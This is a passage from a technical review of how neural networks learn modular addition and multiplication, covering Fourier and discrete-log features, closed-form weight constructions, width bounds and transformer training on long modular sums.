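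In follow-up runs on ten primes between 59 and 113, Nguyen found four to seven key frequencies each time. About 80% of the networks trained with different random seeds at p = 113 used the same mechanism, though their key frequencies varied and their Gini coefficients ranged from 0.45 to 0.61. Nguyen calls the mechanism universal, which is too strong for 80%, and does not describe what the other networks did.

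The periodic structure often appears well before a network generalises. In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar (2026) followed 60 networks during training on multiplication modulo 59, 97 and 113, and measured this structure in the same hidden activations arranged in log order, ordinary order and random orders. The log-order score was the first to cross a fixed threshold in all 60 networks, but this overstates the effect because even untrained networks score higher in log order. When Sivasankar instead required each score to rise by the same amount above its untrained level, log order still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks for every prime. The structure appeared before generalisation in 35 of 39 networks for p = 59 and 97, but in only 12 of 20 for p = 113. The time it appeared also only weakly predicted when a network would grok (rank correlation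 0.18).

### Moving parts between addition and multiplication

Furuta and colleagues also used their freezing method to move parts of a transformer between addition and multiplication. The two operations should be able to share their inner layers if they differ only in their labels. Freezing inner layers taken from one operation sped up learning of the other, even with little training data. But freezing the embedding made the other operation harder to learn, and some combinations failed even with 90% of the table.

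This fits the log explanation well. The inner layers combine waves in the same way whether a wave's angle came from n or from log n. They also do not depend on the exact number of positions on the clock, so the mismatch between 97 and 96 need not be an obstacle. But an addition embedding gives numbers the wrong angles for multiplication, because it uses n instead of log n.

Multiplication could be learned with a frozen random embedding, even though such an embedding holds no labels, probably because it has 128 dimensions, more than the 97 numbers it represents. In that many dimensions, 97 random vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, so the next layer can assign any label to each of them. An embedding trained on addition, by contrast, has shrunk to a few waves, and a linear layer cannot recover a list of logs from them.

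However, a failed transfer does not show that two tasks require different algorithms. Frozen inner layers from a subtraction transformer did not help with addition or multiplication, but they did not work for subtraction either. The successful transfers between addition and multiplication are more informative.

### The same structure without a neural network

Mallinar and colleagues found the log order in a model that has no hidden units and does not use gradient descent. The model is based on a kernel machine, which predicts the answer for a new input from that input's similarity to the training inputs. On its own, a kernel machine cannot learn which features of the input matter. To let it do so, Mallinar and colleagues repeatedly fit the machine, measured which directions in the input changed its outputs most, and stretched the inputs along those directions before the next fit. The measurements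 form the feature matrix, a 2p × 2p table that records how the entries of the two one-hot vectors act together.

With p = 61, test accuracy for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division stayed near zero for about eight rounds, then rose sharply to 100%. For addition and subtraction, the part of the feature matrix that links the two inputs developed diagonal stripes. Each row was a copy of the row above, shifted by one place (or, in a mirrored version, shifted the other way). The Fourier transform splits such a matrix, called circulant, into independent waves, so the stripes are another sign of periodic features.

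For multiplication and division, the matrix had no visible pattern until Mallinar and colleagues sorted its rows and columns by discrete logs to base 2, which revealed the same stripes. They also proved that a matrix that is circulant when sorted by logs to one primitive root is circulant when sorted by logs to any other. Squared networks with 1,024 hidden units, trained on half of each table, had the same stripes in their first-layer weights, though for multiplication and division the stripes again appeared only after sorting.

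To test whether log order helps models learn multiplication, Mallinar and colleagues built random circulant matrices, put them in log order, and used them to transform the inputs before training. An ordinary kernel machine, with no feature learning, could then multiply, and did better than the version that had to learn its features. Neural networks trained on 17.5% of the multiplication table reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs on the transformed inputs, but not within 3,000 epochs on plain one-hot inputs. Because the matrices' values were random, the improvement came from the order alone. This is stronger evidence than a spectrum, which shows only that a trained model contains the pattern, not that the pattern helps it learn.

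### Inputs with a numerical size

All of these models receive numbers as separate symbols, so they can arrange them in any order. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (AlQuabeh et al., 2025) reports that a network without an embedding layer learns addition modulo 97 but fails on multiplication. This seems to contradict *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, whose network learns to multiply without a separate embedding layer.

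The two networks have different inputs. AlquBoj and colleagues fed their network four plain numbers: n, a code for the operation, m, and a code for the equals sign. The number 40, for example, was entered as the value 40 rather than as a one-hot vector. Each first-layer unit multiplies n by a single weight, so it has no list of p weights in which to store logs. AlquBoj and colleagues acknowledge that the first layer of a network with one-hot inputs is itself an embedding. When they gave their network a vector for each number, it learned both operations, with the delay typical of grokking.

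They attribute the failure to the fact that multiplication modulo p is not linearly separable, meaning that a straight boundary cannot separate the pairs with one answer from the rest. But neither is modular addition, because the pairs with a given sum usually lie on two parallel lines with other answers between them. A better explanation is how abruptly the answer changes. When adding, raising n by 1 raises the answer by 1, except where it returns to 0. When multiplying by 40, the answers for n = 0 to 5 are 0, 40, 80, 23, 63 and 6. A network that receives n as a quantity has to build this zigzag out of many bends, whereas a one-hot network can give each number its own weight. Kam and colleagues' network, which could not fit n² + m² from fixed points on a circle, had a similar restriction.

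Lauter and colleagues studied a related task with numerical inputs, motivated by cryptography. One factor is a fixed secret s, and the model must predict a·s modulo p from a. Their transformers read and wrote numbers digit by digit, in bases such as 7, 8 or 9. They could memorise the training data for small primes, but their accuracy on unseen inputs was mostly 0%. Their predictions were about as far off as random guesses. The average distance from the correct answer was between 0.3p and 0.33p, and two random numbers between 0 and p are on average p/3 apart.

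The training procedure may have contributed. Lauter and colleagues stopped a run once held-out loss had risen for five epochs in a row. In Power and colleagues' division experiment, held-out loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before falling, so such a rule could end a run long before any grokking.

Lauter and colleagues also tried to find s directly by treating it as continuous and adjusting it step by step to reduce the error. The error has a deep, narrow valley at the correct s and is almost flat elsewhere, with many small ripples. For p = 42,899, 15 of 20 runs succeeded, taking between 290 and 35,316 steps, which is not consistently better than trying all values in turn.

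*Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic* (Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect such failures. It considers a network trained to tell whether the product of its input and a fixed multiplier, taken modulo p, is even or odd. Training follows the gradient, the direction in which the error falls fastest. In experiments with primes between 300 and 3,000, the gradient at a random starting point hardly depended on which multiplier had produced the data, and this variation shrank roughly in proportion to 1/p. For a large prime, the gradient therefore contains almost no information about what the network should learn.

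One-hot inputs would not make the task learnable with a fixed multiplier, because each value of a occurs in only one example and the weights for an unseen value would never be trained. In the full multiplication table modulo 97, each number occurs in 193 pairs. If half of the table is used for training, each number appears in about 96 different products, which allow the network to learn where on the circle the number belongs.

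## Sums of many numbers in one hidden layer

The cosine weights for n + m also extend to longer sums. The task is to compute

c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + … + c_S·n_S modulo p

for S input numbers and fixed nonzero coefficients c₁ to c_S. The number of possible inputs is now p to the power S. For p = 97 there are 9,409 pairs but 88,529,281 combinations of four numbers, so a lookup table soon becomes impractical.

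*Grokking Modular Polynomials* gives closed-form weights for this task. The network is the one for addition, except that each hidden unit adds S selected weights instead of two and raises the sum to the power S instead of squaring it. Its contribution to output q is

w(q) · (u₁(n₁) + u₂(n₂) + … + u_S(n_S))^S

The weights are again cosines:

u_s(n) = cos(2πk·c_s·n/p + φ_s)

w(q) = cos(2πkq/p + φ_out), with φ_out = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_S

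The input phases are random, as before. With S = 2 and both coefficients equal to 1, this is Gromov's solution for addition. The coefficients only relabel the inputs, and any other relabelling works equally well. The same weights multiply S nonzero numbers if the labels are discrete logarithms and p−1 replaces p.

To add S numbers modulo p, the activation has to change from a square to an S-th power, because a square can multiply only two inputs at a time. A sum of three numbers, for example, needs a term that depends on all three inputs, but the expansion of (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² contains only squares and the pairwise products x₁x₂, x₁x₃ and x₂x₃.

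### Where the factor S!/2^S comes from

Let A_s stand for the angle 2πk·c_s·n_s/p + φ_s. The hidden unit computes (cos A₁ + … + cos A_S)^S, a product of S identical brackets. Multiplying it out means picking one cosine from each bracket in every possible way. A pick that includes every input exactly once can take them in any of S! orders, so the expansion contains

S! · cos A₁ · cos A₂ · … · cos A_S

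Each multiplication of two cosines halves the strength, and combining S cosines takes S−1 multiplications, so the wave cos(A₁ + … + A_S) emerges with strength S!/2^(S−1). The output weight is one more cosine and halves the strength again. Its phase also cancels the input phases, which leaves

(S!/2^S) · cos(2πk(c₁n₁ + … + c_S·n_S − q)/p)

The factor is ½ for two terms, as in the table for addition, ¾ for three and 1½ for four. To give the spike a height of 1, *Grokking Modular Polynomials* multiplies every weight by

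(2^S/(N·S!))^(1/(S+1))

The useful wave is a product of S+1 weights, so these factors combine to 2^S/(N·S!). The 2^S/S! cancels S!/2^S, and the remaining 1/N divides the sum over units by N.

### Why the width grows exponentially

All the other waves keep a random phase and have to cancel across units. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* attributes the growth in width to the number of these waves, which rises exponentially with S, while a network of width N suppresses them only by a factor of 1/N. The paper does not calculate the size of the remaining noise, which is determined by the weights.

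After scaling, one unit contributes 1/N times

(2^S/S!) · cos(output angle) · (cos A₁ + … + cos A_S)^S

At a wrong output, the output cosine has an average square of ½, because the different frequencies put its angle at all positions around the circle. The average square of the whole expression is therefore ½ · (2^S/S!)² times the average of (cos A₁ + … + cos A_S)^(2S) over random angles. That last average is 2.25 for two terms, 29.06 for three and 742.66 for four, which gives 4.5, 25.8 and 165.0. The useful wave accounts for ½ of each figure. The rest is noise, and since the units have independent phases, its variance falls as 1/N:

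| S | Waves per unit | Noise variance at a wrong output | Units for a typical noise of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4.0/N | 100 |
| 3 | 44 | 25.3/N | 630 |
| 4 | 225 | 164.5/N | 4,100 |
| 5 | 1,182 | 1,119/N | 28,000 |

The first row agrees with the earlier estimate for addition, where the unscaled noise was √N and the spike was N/2. For S = 2 to 4, the variance is 1 to 6% higher at the correct output because a few pairs of waves reinforce each other there. With a typical noise of 0.2, the gap between the spike and a wrong output is about 3.5 times the gap's random variation, which is enough for almost every answer to be correct if p is small.

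Each extra term multiplies the noise variance by 6 to 7 in this range, and by about 8.4 when S is large. The number of waves grows only about fivefold per term, but the unwanted waves also become stronger relative to the useful one. For addition, the wave that depends on q alone is twice as strong as the useful one. With four terms it is seven times as strong (10.5 against 1.5), because a fourth power is never negative and so has a large constant part.

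The variance does not depend on p. A larger modulus has more possible wrong outputs, any of which might exceed the spike by chance, but this raises the required width only slowly. The required width depends far more on the number of terms than on the size of the numbers.

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* tested the formula by using it to set the weights of networks with p = 23 and plotting accuracy against width. The networks reached 100% once they were wide enough, and the width needed rose roughly exponentially with the number of terms. The curves slightly overstate typical accuracy, since each point is the best of ten random draws of the phases. The accuracies come from 10,000 random inputs, which is less than 4% of the 279,841 possible inputs for four terms.

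The same paper trained a network with 5,000 hidden units on sums of four numbers modulo 11, using half of the 14,641 possible inputs. The network grokked. Its average inverse participation ratio rose steadily during training, and its units ended with clearly periodic weights. At this width, the formula with random phases would have typical noise of about 0.18, so the network had enough units to use a solution of that kind. The experiment does not show whether training could also produce a solution with fewer units.

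### Turning powers into a product

A narrower solution has to choose the phases so that the unwanted waves cancel exactly. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, and Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, both do this with an identity that writes a product of S numbers as a signed sum of S-th powers:

z₁z₂…z_S = 1/(S!·2^S) · Σ (ε₁ε₂…ε_S) · (ε₁z₁ + ε₂z₂ + … + ε_S·z_S)^S

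The sum runs over all 2^S ways to set each ε to +1 or −1. For S = 2 it has four terms:

(z₁ + z₂)² − (z₁ − z₂)² − (−z₁ + z₂)² + (−z₁ − z₂)²

The first and last squares each equal z₁² + z₂² + 2z₁z₂, and the middle two each equal z₁² + z₂² − 2z₁z₂. Subtracting the middle two from the sum of the first and last cancels the z₁² and z₂² terms and leaves 8z₁z₂. Dividing by 2!·2² = 8 gives z₁z₂.

The general case works for the same reason. If z₁ appears to an even power in some term of the expansion, changing the sign of ε₁ leaves that power unchanged but reverses the sign in front, so the two copies cancel. Only terms with an odd power of every z remain. Since the powers add up to S and there are S numbers, each must have power 1, which leaves the product of all S numbers.

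Half of the terms are redundant. Reversing all the signs at once changes neither the value nor the sign of a term, so 2^(S−1) powers are enough. For three numbers, this leaves four cubes:

24·z₁z₂z₃ = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃)³ − (z₁ + z₂ − z₃)³ − (z₁ − z₂ + z₃)³ + (z₁ − z₂ − z₃)³

For 2, 3 and 5, the right side is 1,000 − 0 − 64 − 216 = 720, and 720/24 = 30.

A hidden unit computes such a power. Shifting a cosine's phase by half a turn reverses its sign, so a group of 2^(S−1) units with suitable phases outputs exactly cos A₁ · cos A₂ · … · cos A_S multiplied by the output cosine. The output weight changes sign whenever an odd number of input weights do, so the output phase still equals the sum of the input phases, up to whole turns. These units therefore belong to the same family as those with random phases.

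*Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) had already used the same pattern of signs to approximate the product of S ordinary numbers with 2^S units, whose activations need not be pure powers. The unwanted low-order terms of the activation's Taylor series cancel in the signed sum, and scaling the inputs down makes the higher-order terms negligible.

### Removing the remaining waves

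The product of cosines is still not the sum modulo p. Multiplied by the output cosine, it splits into 2^S waves of equal strength, one for each choice of plus or minus in

cos(±A₁ ± A₂ … ± A_S − output angle)

Only the wave in which all signs are plus depends on the correct sum. Marchetti and colleagues remove the other waves by using S+1 copies of the set of hidden units, with evenly spaced phases. In copy j, for j from 1 to S+1, every input has phase πj/(S+1) and the output has S times that phase.

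In the useful wave, the S input phases add up to the output phase and cancel it in every copy. In a wave with r minus signs, r of the input phases are subtracted, which leaves a phase of −2πrj/(S+1) in copy j. These leftover phases are evenly spaced around the circle, so the waves add up to exactly 0 across the copies.

With two terms there are three copies. The input phases are 60°, 120° and 180°, and the output phases are 120°, 240° and 360°. The wave for n − m − q has phases of −120°, −240° and −360°. Three equal waves spaced a third of a turn apart cancel at every point. The waves for n − m + q and n + m + q cancel in the same way, while the three waves for n + m − q add up.

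A complete set for one frequency takes (S+1)·2^(S−1) units. With one set for each of the floor(p/2) distinct frequencies, where floor means rounding down, the total is

N = (S+1) · 2^(S−1) · floor(p/2)

The useful waves then combine as they did for addition. For two terms and p = 97, this takes 6 × 48 = 288 units, fewer than the 776 in the exact construction by Mohamadi and colleagues.

Li and colleagues need more units because they split up the cosine differently. They use the ordinary angle-addition rules to expand cos(A₁ + … + A_S − output angle) into 2^S products of sines and cosines, and build each product from 2^(S−1) powers. This gives 2^(2S−1) units per frequency, or 2^(2S−1)·(p−1)/2 in total. Replacing the 2^S products with S+1 shifted copies makes the network narrower by a factor of 2^S/(S+1):

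| S | p | Marchetti and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97 | 288 | 384 | 9,409 |
| 3 | 97 | 768 | 1,536 | 912,673 |
| 4 | 47 | 920 | 2,944 | 4,879,681 |
| 5 | 23 | 1,056 | 5,632 | 6,436,343 |

Exact cancellation can require a wider network than random phases, because its width grows in proportion to p, whereas the noise from random phases does not depend on p. With four terms and p = 47, a network with 920 random-phase units would have a typical noise of 0.42, too much for reliable answers, while the exact network has none. But the exact network needs 20 more units each time p increases by 1, so for p above about 200 it needs more than the 4,100 units that bring the random-phase noise down to 0.2.

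### Sufficient widths and lower bounds

Both widths are sufficient to compute the sum exactly, but a narrower network might also work.

The theorem of Li and colleagues is about networks with the largest margin. The margin is the smallest gap, over all inputs, between the correct output and the highest wrong one, with the overall size of the weights held fixed. Training with very weak regularisation (a penalty on large weights) favours such networks, if it finds the best solution available. They prove that with at least 2^(2S−1)·(p−1)/2 units, every unit in a maximum-margin network uses a single frequency, its output phase equals the sum of its input phases, and the network uses every frequency. This explains why a trained network might use cosines rather than another solution, which a formula alone cannot explain.

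Their introduction calls this number of units necessary, but the proof shows only that it is sufficient, and they add that the bound may not be the tightest. The narrower construction suggests that a tighter bound exists. All its units have the required form, and it separates the correct output equally well for every input, so by the same argument it should also reach the maximum margin. For four terms modulo 47, 920 units would then be enough.

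Marchetti and colleagues describe the exponential factor as optimal, citing a Theorem B.7 that appears in their appendix as a remark. The remark relies on a result from *The Solution to Waring's Problem for Monomials* (Carlini, Catalisano and Geramita, 2011), which gives the smallest number of powers that add up to any given product of variables. For x₁^b₁ · … · x_S^b_S, with the exponents in increasing order, the number is (b₂+1)·(b₃+1)·…·(b_S+1). If all exponents are 1, it is 2^(S−1), so the signed-power identity cannot be shortened, even with complex coefficients.

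This lower bound holds for a group of units that must output z₁z₂…z_S for all values of the z's. The whole network has an easier task, because each input can take only p values and different products can share units. The bound on one product therefore does not by itself give a bound on the sum modulo p.

The case p = 2 shows that the difference matters. A sum modulo 2 depends only on whether T, the number of ones among the inputs, is odd or even. If a hidden unit gives each input the weight b/S when it is 0 and b/S + 1 when it is 1, the unit computes (T + b)^S. With S+1 such units, each with a different b, the output layer can form any polynomial in T of degree up to S. Since T has only S+1 possible values, one of these polynomials gives the right answer for every T. For ten terms, 11 units are enough, while the construction with shifted phases uses 5,632.

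The same idea works for larger moduli if the units use the counts of all p residues instead of T. The width is then the number of ways to choose S residues when order doesn't matter and repeats are allowed, which is 66 for ten terms modulo 3. For any fixed p, the width grows only as a power of S, so exponential growth can be avoided with ordinary one-hot inputs. At the sizes in the table above, however, counting needs far more units, such as 230,300 for four terms modulo 47.

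These networks are consistent with the experiments of Marchetti and colleagues, whose inputs are one-hot vectors with their average subtracted. The construction for p = 2 depends on adding a constant to a list of weights, which has no effect on such inputs. The remark does not settle whether their setting requires exponential width. For ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output 0 otherwise, *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) proves a lower bound for the whole task that grows only in proportion to S/p.

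### Training at different widths

Marchetti and colleagues trained 2,205 networks to compare the width needed in practice with their formula. They used every modulus from 2 to 22, prime or not, 21 widths from 18 to 378, and sums of two to six terms. They drew fresh random inputs at every step and stopped each run when the loss had fallen by 99.9%, or after a million steps. They mention quadratic activations in the results caption, but a squared unit cannot combine more than two inputs, so the longer sums must have used higher powers.

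The width needed for near-perfect learning rose with both p and S, which the authors consider consistent with their formula, (S+1)·2^(S−1)·floor(p/2). The caption describes the line for this formula as a theoretical lower bound, but the appendix correctly describes it as a sufficient threshold. Some narrower networks still performed well by finding partial solutions, though their training was often unstable.

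The experiment tests the formula much better for short sums than for long ones. For two and three terms, the largest thresholds are 66 and 176 units, well within the range of widths tested. For six terms, the threshold is 224 units for p = 2 and 3, and at least 448 for every other modulus, which is more than the widest network had. A failed run shows only that training did not find a solution, and a solution narrower than the threshold might still exist.

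Li and colleagues trained networks on half of all possible inputs for each of the last three tasks in the table above, using exactly the widths their theorem requires. After training, each unit's weights were concentrated almost entirely at one frequency, and the units were spread almost evenly over all frequencies. Both results match the theorem. But they tested only one width per task, so the experiments don't show whether networks with fewer units would have learned the same solution.

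They also found that grokking in transformers weakens as sums grow from two to five numbers, with a shorter delay between fitting the training data and generalising. They suggest that longer sums are too complex for a network to fit before it has learned useful features, which leaves less time for pure memorisation. However, they also reduced the modulus from 97 to 31, 11 and 5 to keep the datasets similar in size, and the sizes still ranged from 3,125 to 29,791. The changes in modulus and dataset size could also have affected the delay.

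The activation does not have to be an exact power. Marchetti and colleagues tried several standard activations and found that how the network learned depended on whether the activation's Taylor series around 0 contained an S-th power. The tanh function has a cubic term but no quadratic one. Networks with tanh learned sums of three numbers much as the power networks did, one frequency after another, but on sums of two they seemed to learn several frequencies at once. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, has a quadratic term but no cubic one, and showed the opposite pattern. Networks without the matching term still learned, so they must have combined their inputs differently. ReLU has no Taylor series at 0 because of its kink, yet its learning curves also resembled those of the power networks.

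The width needed to sum S numbers in one hidden layer grows exponentially with S because the layer must multiply all S cosines in a single step. Rolnick and Tegmark (2017), in *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions*, similarly proved that for approximating natural classes of real polynomials, the number of units needed grows exponentially with the number of variables in one hidden layer, but only linearly in deep networks. For sums modulo p, recurrent and layered networks can likewise avoid exponential width by adding two numbers at a time.

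## Sums of many numbers with depth, recurrence or sine units

Addition is associative, so a network can compute a long sum in stages. A network that can add two numbers modulo p only needs a way to use its output as an input. Marchetti and colleagues build two such networks, one recurrent and one layered.

### Adding one number at a time

Let the matrices U, V and W collect the weight lists u, v and w of all hidden units in the two-number network. U and V have one row per unit, and W has one column per unit. For two inputs x₁ and x₂, encoded as one-hot vectors, the network computes

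W(Ux₁ + Vx₂)²

where each unit squares its own value. The recurrent network uses the same hidden units again at every step:

h₂ = (Ux₁ + Vx₂)²

h_s = (M·h_{s−1} + Vx_s)², for s = 3 to S

output = W·h_S

The only new matrix is M = UW. Multiplying h₂ by W gives the two-number network's output, which spikes at n₁ + n₂, and multiplying that output by U feeds it back in as an input. M combines both steps, so the running total stays in the hidden layer until the end.

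This works because the exact two-number solution returns its answer in the same form as its inputs. With suitable scaling, its output is 1 − 1/p at the correct residue and −1/p everywhere else, which is a one-hot vector with its average subtracted. The subtraction doesn't affect the next step because the cosines in each row of U add up to 0.

Random phases are much less suitable. With p = 97 and 500 units, the typical noise at each output is about 0.09, which is harmless when the network only has to find the largest output. But the errors over all 97 outputs have a combined size of about 0.9, while the vector has a size of about 1. The recurrent network has no rounding step, so it would pass these errors on.

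To write out M, number the exact solution's six units per frequency by j = 1, 2, 3 and a sign ε = ±1. Their weights are

u(n) = cos(2πkn/p + πj/3)

v(m) = ε · cos(2πkm/p + πj/3)

w(q) = ε · (2/(3p)) · cos(2πkq/p + 2πj/3)

Waves of different frequencies cancel when summed over all residues, so M connects only units that share a frequency. Within a frequency, the weight from unit (j, ε) to unit (j′, ε′) is

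(ε/3) · cos(π(j′ − 2j)/3)

which is always ±1/3 or ±1/6, whatever the values of k and p. For p = 97, M therefore consists of 48 identical blocks of 6 × 6 weights, with zeros everywhere else. The width stays at 288 units for any number of terms.

### Adding in pairs

The layered network adds neighbouring pairs at the same time, then pairs of those results, and so on. With four terms it has two hidden layers:

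a = (Ux₁ + Vx₂)² and b = (Ux₃ + Vx₄)²

c = (UWa + VWb)²

output = Wc

The network for a sum of S terms, where S is a power of 2, has log₂ S hidden layers. Sums of other lengths can be padded with zeros. The first layer contains S/2 copies of the two-number network, the next contains S/4, and so on, which makes S − 1 copies in total. The first layer is the widest, and its width grows in proportion to S.

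For example, 3 + 5 + 6 + 2 is 16, which equals 2 modulo 7. The recurrent network uses 18 hidden units to compute 3 + 5 = 1, then 1 + 6 = 0, then 0 + 2 = 2. The tree uses 36 units in its first layer to compute 3 + 5 = 1 and 6 + 2 = 1, and 18 units in its second to compute 1 + 1 = 2. Both networks produce 6/7 at output 2 and −1/7 at the other outputs. The exact network with one hidden layer would need 120 units, each computing a fourth power.

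The difference grows quickly with the number of terms. For 16 terms modulo 97, the exact construction with one hidden layer needs about 27 million units. The tree needs 4,320 units in four layers, and the recurrent network needs 288 units and 15 steps.

### Whether training finds these networks

Marchetti and colleagues describe these results as constructive, meaning that they prove the weights exist but not that gradient descent reaches them. Their evidence from training comes from recurrent networks that add pairs of residues, each component modulo n. These networks learned one frequency pattern after another, and the trained M became approximately block-diagonal, as expected from the construction. Marchetti and colleagues call this partial evidence and say that showing that training reliably finds such solutions would take substantially more.

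Composing permutations, which are reorderings of a fixed set of objects, is also associative, although the order matters. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) reports that a single-layer recurrent network learns to compose them. This shows that training can succeed, but not what the network computes.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied transformers trained on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. They changed the first permutation, restored the original activations for an initial stretch of the sequence in one layer, and checked whether the original answer returned. The length of the stretch they had to restore grew exponentially with the layer's depth. Combining the permutations in a tree would produce this pattern, because each layer doubles the number of permutations that one position has combined. They found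 no sign of step-by-step composition.

Some of the models that Li, Guo and Andreas trained first computed whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which is a sum modulo 2, and used a tree-like method for the rest. Even the order of the training data could determine which method a model learned. They caution that the patterns are necessary but not sufficient evidence for either algorithm. They also trained the models to give the correct answer after every permutation, whereas a network trained only on the final sum gets no such help with its intermediate results.

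### Two sine units for any number of terms

In the networks described so far, the input weights are cosines, and the hidden layer has to multiply them to obtain the cosine of a sum. A unit that outputs the sine of its input avoids this multiplication because its weights can be the angles themselves. It adds the angles and takes the sine of their sum.

*Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* uses this to add any number of terms with two hidden units. All positions share the same weights, 2πn/p for the number n, and the second unit also has a bias of π/2. If T is the ordinary sum of all the terms, the network computes

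h₁ = sin(2πT/p)

h₂ = sin(2πT/p + π/2) = cos(2πT/p)

output q = sin(2πq/p) · h₁ + cos(2πq/p) · h₂ = cos(2π(T − q)/p)

The output peaks at q = T modulo p. Adding p to T adds a full turn to the angle and leaves both units unchanged, so the activation reduces T modulo p. For 3 + 5 + 6 + 2 modulo 7, output 2 has the value 1, and the closest wrong outputs, 1 and 3, have the value 0.623.

Without biases, two units are still enough for any one fixed S. The second unit's weights become 2πn/p + π/(2S), which spreads the quarter turn evenly over the S terms, but these weights work only for that S. To cover all lengths without biases, the paper uses floor((p−1)/2) units, one for each frequency. These units can only produce sines, which are all 0 when T is a multiple of p, so the network cannot determine the residue in that case. For odd p its accuracy is 1 − 1/p, or about 99% for p = 97.

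The two-unit network uses a single frequency, so its margin is small. Giving each frequency its own pair of units widens the margin. For p = 97 there are 48 frequencies, so this larger network has 96 units, which is still far narrower than any of the networks with powers. Its width does not depend on S.

### What ReLU networks cannot do

The same paper proves that a ReLU network with shared weights and no biases needs at least

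N ≥ (S − p)/(p + 2)

hidden units to be correct on every input of length S. The proof considers inputs made up of s ones and S − s zeros. As s rises from 0 to S, the correct answer changes at every step. Each ReLU unit has at most one kink along this path, so N units divide it into at most N + 1 pieces on which every output is a straight line. At each step, the output for the old answer has to fall below the output for the new one. On a straight piece, the difference between two outputs can cross zero only once. Counting the crossings for all p pairs of neighbouring answers, and allowing for at most 2N steps that touch a kink, gives the bound.

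The abstract summarises this bound as requiring width to grow linearly with the number of terms. That is correct for very long sums, but for p = 97 the bound is zero or negative up to 97 terms and requires only ten units for 1,000 terms. The bound also does not establish how many units are enough. The paper's ReLU construction needs about 30 million units for three terms modulo 97, though the paper attributes the construction's exponential growth to its proof technique.

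A further theorem states that no such ReLU network is exact at two lengths that differ modulo p. Without biases, doubling all the inputs of a ReLU network doubles its outputs, which leaves its answer unchanged. Three ones and six ones must therefore get the same answer, although their sums are 3 and 6. This argument doesn't apply to ReLU networks with biases, which can fit any finite set of inputs, including inputs of several lengths, if they have enough units.

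### Sample size and length in sine networks

The paper proves that if a sine network of fixed width fits all its training examples, its error on new inputs of the same length is at most proportional to √(p/n), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of examples. The number of examples needed for a given accuracy therefore grows roughly in proportion to p, even though there are p^S possible inputs. Common training methods cannot do much better, because with a random output layer, Adam and gradient descent treat the p answers as interchangeable symbols and cannot learn when to give an answer that is missing from the training data. For large p, these methods need at least about 3.6p examples to reach 1% error.

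The upper bound assumes that training has found weights that fit the data, which the paper does not prove. It does prove that some sine networks are correct at every length, but not that a network trained on short sums will handle longer ones.

In experiments, however, trained sine networks did handle longer sums. The paper trained networks with 1,024 hidden units on a mixture of sums with 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 13 and 19 terms, and tested them on sums of up to 811 terms. With at least 8,000 training examples, sine networks without biases were perfect on the training lengths and almost perfect on much longer sums. ReLU networks did poorly even on the training lengths and fell to chance on long sums. These results are somewhat optimistic because the paper reports the best of seven weight-decay settings separately for each test. Adding biases made the sine networks accurate over a wider range of lengths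 and settings.

A one-layer transformer that added three numbers modulo 97 also reached high test accuracy with fewer examples when it used sine units instead of ReLU or GELU. But none of these experiments shows that training finds the two-unit formula. The networks in the length tests had 512 times as many units as the formula, and training began to fail when networks were made narrow enough.

### Training transformers on sums of up to 128 terms

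The longest sums with large moduli come from ordinary transformers, trained without a formula for their weights. In *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to add as many as 128 numbers modulo primes as large as 974,269. The earlier results they list have at most six terms and moduli of at most 1,000.

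Their main change was to put extra zeros in many training examples, so that the model was also trained on sums with only a few varying terms. They encoded each number n as the point (cos(2πn/p), sin(2πn/p)) on a circle, which gives the model one frequency in advance, and the model output another point. A model that has learned nothing minimises its squared error by always outputting the centre of the circle, so they added a penalty for outputs near the centre.

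With 16 terms modulo 257, this approach put 99.8% of answers within 1 of the true sum, where the tolerance was 0.5% of the modulus. Training on uniformly random inputs with the standard loss gave 1.3%, about what guessing would achieve. With 128 terms modulo 974,269, the score was 93.3%, but at the same 0.5% tolerance an answer counts as correct if it is within 4,871 of the true sum.

Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, object that the extra zeros make the training examples unlike the test examples. Their method leaves the inputs alone and changes the question:

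1. Draw all S numbers uniformly from 0 to p−1.
2. With probability 1 − r, train the model to give the sum modulo p.
3. With probability r, train it to give the sum modulo Kp, where K is a whole number such as 4.
4. At test time, use only the answer modulo p.

A sum of 64 random residues modulo 97 averages 3,072, which is almost 32 times the modulus. With K = 4, the auxiliary modulus is 388, and the same sum is only about eight times as large. The answers to the two tasks are also consistent. For example, 3,072 leaves remainder 356 modulo 388, and both 3,072 and 356 leave remainder 65 modulo 97. If the model represents numbers as points on circles, it uses one circle for p and another for Kp, for both inputs and answers. If it uses separate symbols, the number of possible answers grows from p to Kp.

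Kikuchi and colleagues compared this method with the extra zeros in a four-layer transformer:

| Terms | Modulus | Training examples | Counted as correct | Auxiliary modulus | Extra zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 97 | 1 million | exact answer | 99.9% | 92.6% |
| 64 | 97 | 1 million | exact answer | 97.4% | 58.7% |
| 64 | 433 | 1 million | exact answer | 53.8% | 11.4% |
| 128 | 974,269 | 1 million | within 5% of modulus | 97.0% | 9.5% |
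| 128 | 974,269 | 10 million | within 5% of modulus | 100.0% | 93.9% |

Guessing would score about 10% in the last two rows. The abstract gives the same percentages for 64 terms and a tenth of the data, but the paper's results table gives them for the sizes shown here.

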